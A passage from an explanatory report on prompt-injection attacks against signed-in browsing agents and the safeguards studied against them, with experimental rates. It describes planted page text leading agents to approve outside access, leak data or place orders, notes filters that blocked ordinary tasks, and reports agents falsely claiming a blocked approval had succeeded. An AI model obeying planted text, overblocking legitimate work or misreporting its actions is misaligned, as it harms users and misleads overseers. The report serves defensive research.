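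The product demonstrations therefore mostly involved different kinds of access from the experiments that measured rates. Brave and Zenity used signed-in accounts on real products, while LoginTrap measured rates for agents that already held the secrets. WASP and Hossen's experiment come closest to combining the two approaches, because both measured rates inside a user's account, though not on a live service.

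Estimating real risk from any of these rates requires knowing how many people run agents while signed in, and to which accounts. Columbus reports that Muse passed 2.5 million downloads in its first 13 days, but download counts don't measure how many users connected a mailbox or other account. Employers may not know this about their own staff, because corporate security teams had no central view of what the agent could access on employees' behalf.

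## What can stop the action before it takes effect

If a planted review gets the pizzeria customer's agent to add a case of wine to the order, several safeguards could still stop the purchase before the shop accepts it and money changes hands. The agent's maker may have told the model never to buy anything the user didn't ask for. The browser may require the user's approval, or keep a page from opening or certain data from being sent. The shop may also reject the order.

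The table follows the action outward, from the model to the service that receives the request.

| Safeguard | Credential exfiltration it can stop | Forced clicks it can stop | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Any, if the model complies | Any, if the model complies | An occasional refusal of a legitimate task |
| Confirmation by the user | Leaks that trigger a prompt | Actions that trigger a prompt | Interruptions, and the effort of reading them |
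| Limits on sites and outgoing data | Transfers outside the limits | Clicks on blocked sites and, in some designs, actions that a stranger's text influenced | Blocked tasks or extra prompts |
| Check by the receiving service | Only leaks that take the form of a grant or an account change | Actions on services that make the check | Requests have to be specific |

### Telling the model what it may approve

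A written policy is the easiest safeguard to add, since a developer only has to put a few sentences in the agent's standing instructions. Strictly speaking, it addresses the obedience condition, because it is meant to change what the agent decides.

Hossen tried such a policy on Claude Haiku 4.5, in the scenario where the user asks only for a summary, but a note on the page leads the agent to approve access for an outside application. Under the policy, only the user's task could authorise access, and the model was to treat page text as untrusted, refuse any unrelated approval requested on a page, and still finish the summary.

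The agent still approved access in 7 of 10 runs, compared with all 10 without the policy. With so few runs, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five even if the policy did nothing (Fisher's exact test). But agents submitted the attacker's request in all 143 of the study's attack runs without the policy, so the policy probably did prevent a few approvals. It also interfered slightly with legitimate requests, as the agent completed the approval in 9 of 10 runs when the user had asked for it.

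Under the same policy, only 1 attack in 10 succeeded on another version of the pages. That version labelled the parties in its web addresses and markup, marked the attacker's note as untrusted, and used standard terms for the consent screen. Real attackers don't label their notes as untrusted, so a developer who tested the policy only on those pages would have badly overestimated its effectiveness. Because the two versions differed in several ways, the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

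The ICML study of simple websites found that even leading models disclosed sensitive data after being explicitly told not to. That is close to a test of whether a policy protects passwords, which Hossen did not run.

### Checking one model with another

Some products have a second model review the actions the first one proposes. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Chrome's User Alignment Critic, which vetoes any action that doesn't serve the user's stated goal. The critic receives only a description of the proposed action, never the page itself, so text planted in the page can't reach it directly. Parker gives no figures for how many attacks it catches.

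Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes two classifiers, one that screens incoming content for planted instructions and one that checks each action before it runs. Anthropic reports an attack success rate below 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8 in internal tests. Those tests combine techniques already known to work, and Anthropic warns that the risk "is not zero".

False alarms are the main drawback of detection. Wang and colleagues tested five published detectors on clean pages and on pages with planted text. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the planted text but flagged 6% to 44% of the clean pages, depending on the type of site. BrowseSafe missed between 41% and 64% of the planted text. None of the five had both few misses and few false alarms. The tests did not include the detectors that Google or Anthropic uses.

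Detection may also be getting harder. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and less often simply tell the model to ignore its instructions. A filter has little to recognise in a note that reads like an ordinary workplace request, as Hossen's did.

### Asking the user

A confirmation prompt lets a person decide whether the action goes ahead. Products differ in when they display one, as Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Parker's article and OpenAI's help pages show.

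| Product | Asks the user about | Does not allow |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome (August and November 2026) | Granting authorisations, changing permission settings, entering potentially sensitive information, downloading files, opening financial sites | Purchases, creating accounts, permanent deletions |
| Gemini in Chrome (December 2025) | Opening banking and medical sites, signing in with Google's password manager, purchases, messages and other consequential actions | Direct access by the model to stored passwords |
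| ChatGPT's agent, including in Atlas | High-impact actions; on some sensitive sites, such as those of banks, it also checks that the user is watching | In Atlas: running code in the browser, downloading files, installing extensions |

These lists cover much of what researchers have demonstrated. Claude in Chrome, for example, should ask the user before it approves an outside application's access. Hossen ran Claude Haiku 4.5 in a different framework that had no such confirmation step, so the experiment doesn't show how the extension would have behaved.

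The lists of blocked sites also change. Anthropic used to block Claude in Chrome from banking sites, but by November 2026 the extension instead asked for permission to open financial sites.

How a product decides when to ask for confirmation matters as much as which actions require it. Chrome checks sites against a fixed list of sensitive ones, so a manipulated model can't skip the prompt. For purchases and messages, Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause", because the user sees a prompt only if something recognises that a particular click is consequential. In Zenity's demonstration on Atlas, an order went through despite a restriction on purchases.

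Anthropic lets users choose how often Claude needs their approval. In manual mode, users must approve each action. In automatic mode, the default in the side panel of Anthropic's Cowork product, a safety check determines when to interrupt. A third mode skips both the routine prompts and the automatic check. According to the guide, a few actions, including granting authorisations, need explicit permission in every mode.

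All of this depends on people reading the prompts, and the studies of browsing-agent defences provide little evidence that they do. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) assume an ideal user who can always tell a safe request from an unsafe one. The older evidence that Hossen cites is discouraging. Researchers have got people to grant browser permissions unintentionally, and consent phishing works only because some signed-in people approve a request on a genuine screen. This shows that some people approve things they shouldn't, but not how often they would do so with an agent.

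Users will probably struggle to pay attention to approval prompts because almost all of them are harmless. Zverev and colleagues' defence requires 1.84 approvals per completed task. If one task in 1,000 ran into an attack that produced a single malicious prompt, the user would see about 1,840 legitimate prompts for every malicious one. A user who approved every prompt without reading it would almost never be wrong.

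Let *q* be the chance that a harmful action triggers a prompt and *r* the chance that the user then refuses. The action goes through with probability

1 − *qr*.

If a product asks for confirmation before 95% of harmful actions and users refuse half of those requests, 52.5% of harmful actions still go through. Asking before every harmful action would lower that only to 50%. Once a product asks about most harmful actions, further improvement depends mainly on users refusing more of them.

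One approach is to reduce the number of attacks that reach a consent prompt. *What It Is, Not What It Says* presents a design called INTACT, which shows the model one page element at a time, so that text in an advertisement can't influence what the agent does with the checkout button. It also asks the user before any action on third-party content. In tests on 1,091 real web pages, 12.8% of attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional one, and those that did could at most trigger a request for consent. The design disrupted 3.7% of tasks. It assumes that the site is honest, so it isn't meant to protect against fake shops.

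### Limits on sites and outgoing data

Limiting which sites an agent can open protects against both harms, because the agent can't read secrets or press buttons on a site it can't open. The limit works no matter what the agent has read, provided the software that enforces it is sound. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) disclosed a fault in the list of permitted sites in Browser Use, the framework used in several of the experiments. The developers fixed it in version 0.1.45, and *CVE-2025-47241* (2025), an entry in the database of the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists only earlier versions as affected.

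Users rarely know in advance which sites a task will need, so Chrome tries to identify them automatically. Parker describes a design with two sets of origins for each task. The agent can only read from origins in the first set, but it can both read from and act on those in the second. The model never receives a frame from an origin outside these sets. The component that admits new origins doesn't see web content, which addresses part of Roesner and Kohlbrenner's worry that a hostile page might influence it. Google's first version used a single set of origins that the agent could both read and act on. Parker expects to adjust the system to reduce friction, acknowledging that it will sometimes interfere with legitimate tasks.

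An agent can also leak data in the address of a page it opens. Chrome therefore limits model-written addresses to known, public ones. OpenAI has a similar safeguard, meant only to stop the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address. It doesn't guarantee that a page is free of harmful instructions, and it doesn't cover forced clicks or passwords typed into forms.

SOPGuard asks the user before text from one origin goes to another. It is less strict than the Trail of Bits rule because it checks only the origins that contributed to the text the agent is about to type, not every origin the agent has read. If the pizzeria's customer wants to use a discount code from the mailbox, SOPGuard asks once, when the agent enters the code.

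It is hard to tell where a piece of text came from after the agent has summarised or combined its sources. SOPGuard uses the model to identify them. Wang and colleagues scored the results with the Jaccard coefficient, the number of origins in both the predicted and the correct set divided by the number in either, so 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3 averaged at least 0.955 with two to ten origins. Attaching every origin in the history would make this identification unnecessary, but it scored poorly and would cause many needless prompts. SOPGuard is more convenient, but its protection depends partly on a model's judgement.

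ChatGPT Atlas, which had no such defence, followed planted text and moved private data to another site in 99 of 150 runs on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard into BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser. With GPT-5.4 and handwritten attacks, BrowserOS alone moved the data in 3% to 100% of runs, depending on the pair of sites. With SOPGuard the rate was zero, as long as the user refused to allow the transfer. Any loss of usefulness was hard to detect, with the share of ordinary tasks completed falling by at most 0.8 percentage points across twelve comparisons.

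SOPGuard offers much less protection against forced clicks. In Hossen's webhook scenario, the agent copies an address from one site into a form on another, which SOPGuard should flag. In the consent scenario, the agent presses a button and types nothing, so there is no text to check. Nobody has tested SOPGuard on either scenario.

### Tracking what influenced an action

Zverev and colleagues argue that the boundary between sites is the wrong one to enforce. Many legitimate tasks move data between sites, and some attacks stay within one site, such as getting an agent to post private account details in a public comment. Their system, SPIDES, uses information-flow control, a long-established technique that labels data and restricts what it can influence and where it can go.

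Each part of a page carries two labels. One records whether the site's operator vouches for the content, and the other lists who may read it. On the pizzeria's menu, the prices would be trusted and public, the reviews untrusted and public, and the saved card number trusted but readable only by the user and the pizzeria. The user keeps a list of sites whose labels SPIDES should accept, and SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted.

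The agent sees a placeholder where each untrusted review would be. It can order a margherita without reading any of the reviews. If the user asks for whichever pizza the reviewers like best, the agent can either pass the hidden reviews to a separate model that has no tools, whose answer also stays hidden, or reveal the reviews to itself. Once the agent has read them, SPIDES treats the agent's later decisions as potentially influenced by strangers.

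Two rules then apply.

- **Trusted action:** an action that could use the authority of the user's account goes ahead only if no untrusted content has influenced the decision or its details.
- **Permitted flow:** private data may go to an origin only if that origin is among the permitted readers of everything that went into the data.

Clicks and submissions on a trusted site must satisfy the trusted action rule. Actions that merely send data, such as typing into a form without submitting it, need to satisfy only one of the two. If an action fails, SPIDES asks the user to approve it. An agent that had read the reviews would therefore need approval to place the order, even if no review contained an attack.

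The researchers built 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks, half aimed at unauthorised actions and half at leaks. To remove the model's resistance from the test, in 50 of the attacks the software replaced the model's reply with the attacker's chosen actions once planted instructions reached it. The other six attacks planted misleading data and left the model to respond. This test was nearly the reverse of the one by Johnson, Pham and Le, which measured obedience and let every action through.

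| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, SPIDES | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, SOPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% | 96% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% | 95% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% | 93% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% | 58% | 53% |

No attack succeeded against SPIDES. With three of the models, SPIDES lowered the task completion rate by 5 to 11 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 completed more tasks with SPIDES than without it, because Anthropic's safety filters had blocked some ordinary tasks that exposed credentials to the model, and SPIDES hid the credentials.

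SOPGuard kept the task completion rate within three percentage points of an undefended agent's, but most attacks succeeded against it. However, 26 of the 56 attacks stayed within a single site, and SOPGuard was not designed to stop those. It required 0.22 approvals per completed task, compared with 1.84 for SPIDES. SPIDES roughly doubled the estimated cost of running the model, to between $0.37 and $1.42 per task.

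The zero result depends on correct labels and on a user who refuses every malicious request. Zverev and colleagues labelled the test sites themselves, but on the real web each site's operator would have to do it. The researchers compare this work to adding accessibility information, which many sites already provide.

INTACT is more doubtful, noting that sites are slow to adopt even established security measures and that an operator often doesn't know what third-party scripts will add to a page. In its sample of real pages, the browser's standard records attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. It also cites a test of a related defence in which one mislabelled element raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6%.

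### A check by the service

The service that receives a request can compare it with what the user asked for. Hossen's version uses an "authority envelope", a list of the exact applications, accounts and webhook addresses that the task permits. The service receives the list before the agent opens any page, so nothing on a page can change it. When the user asks only for a summary, the list is empty and the service rejects every approval.

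In all 70 attack runs with this check, the agents sent the attacker's request, some more than once, and the service rejected all 103 requests. In the 73 control runs where the user's task named the approval or the address, every request went through. The check also caught the five runs in which Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve access to the wrong account.

Repeating the test many more times would add little, because the service compares two values no matter how persuasive the note is. The remaining uncertainty is whether a real service could obtain a correct list.

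In the experiment, Hossen supplied the list of what the user had authorised. In some runs the list was ready-made, and in others a simple program extracted it from the user's request. That program recognised only the two forms of request that the study used for authorised tasks, and treated any other request as authorising nothing. Interpreting ordinary language would require a more capable component, which would make its own mistakes. Real applications also choose which permissions to request, so the list would have to cover those too.

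The service must also identify when an agent is driving the session, and must receive the list through a channel that web pages can't write to. A company that runs agents on its own applications controls both ends and could arrange this. An outside service would need a common standard. Several proposals describe how to send an agent's permissions with its requests. Google (2026) has a related draft called WebMCP, which lets websites offer tools to agents and includes a way to ask for the user's input when an agent runs one. How consent should be handled between the parties is still under discussion.

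The drawback is that users have to make specific requests. "Complete any pending setup tasks" contains no address, so the service would reject even a legitimate webhook until the user repeated the request with the address in it. Hossen did not measure how often that would happen.

This check protects against forced approvals and registrations on services that adopt it. It can't stop an agent from typing a password into a fake login page, because the attacker runs the service that receives the password.

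Even when the service blocks a request, the agent can still repeat the planted instruction to its user. In 49 of the 53 runs where the service had blocked an approval, the agent's final report listed approving the access as a next step. In two other runs, it wrongly stated that the access had been approved. Hossen therefore recommends that the service send its decision directly to the user, not through the agent's summary.

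### The dispute over signed-in use

Some researchers think people should not yet give these agents access to their accounts. Willison, writing about Atlas, called the security and privacy risks "insurmountably high" and would not trust any such product until security researchers had given it "a very thorough beating". Willison also complained that Atlas's main defence seemed to be a user who watches everything the agent does. Trail of Bits similarly advises running agents in a separate browser without the user's cookies.

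Developers accept that some risk will remain and argue for several layers of protection. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Parker says the aim is to make attacks difficult and costly. OpenAI tells users of its agent that the safeguards "don't eliminate all risks". The case for accepting those risks is that an agent without access to users' accounts can't do much of what people want from it.

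How much several layers help depends on whether they fail together. For two layers, the chance that an attack passes both is

P(passes first) × P(passes second | passes first).

If a second layer catches 90% of attacks in general but only 10% of those that got past the first, it adds very little. Anthropic's safeguards from November 2025, for instance, stopped most of the attacks that got past the model in the original test, but very few of the red-teamers' later ones. Layers of different kinds should be less likely to fail together, because a note that gets past both a model and a classifier has no effect on a service that compares two account names.

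The two sides are closer in their practical advice than in their arguments. Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. It strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome to manage finances, handle legal documents or work with sites that contain other people's personal information. Taken literally, the last warning would rule out most mailboxes and social networks, where many of the demonstrated attacks took place. Anthropic also holds users responsible for whatever the agent buys or sends on their behalf.

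Johnson, Pham and Le expect commercial pressure to work against caution because customers will prefer agents that ask for approval less often. Anthropic made automatic approval a default, which fits that prediction, as does the option to skip approvals altogether. But Perplexity tightened Comet's confirmation requirements after Zenity's report, and Claude in Chrome still refuses to make purchases.

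Showing users fewer approval prompts doesn't necessarily make them less safe. If they approve most prompts without reading them, they might answer more carefully when prompted only about the few most dangerous actions. Testing this would require counting how many malicious requests real users approve with frequent prompts and with only those few.
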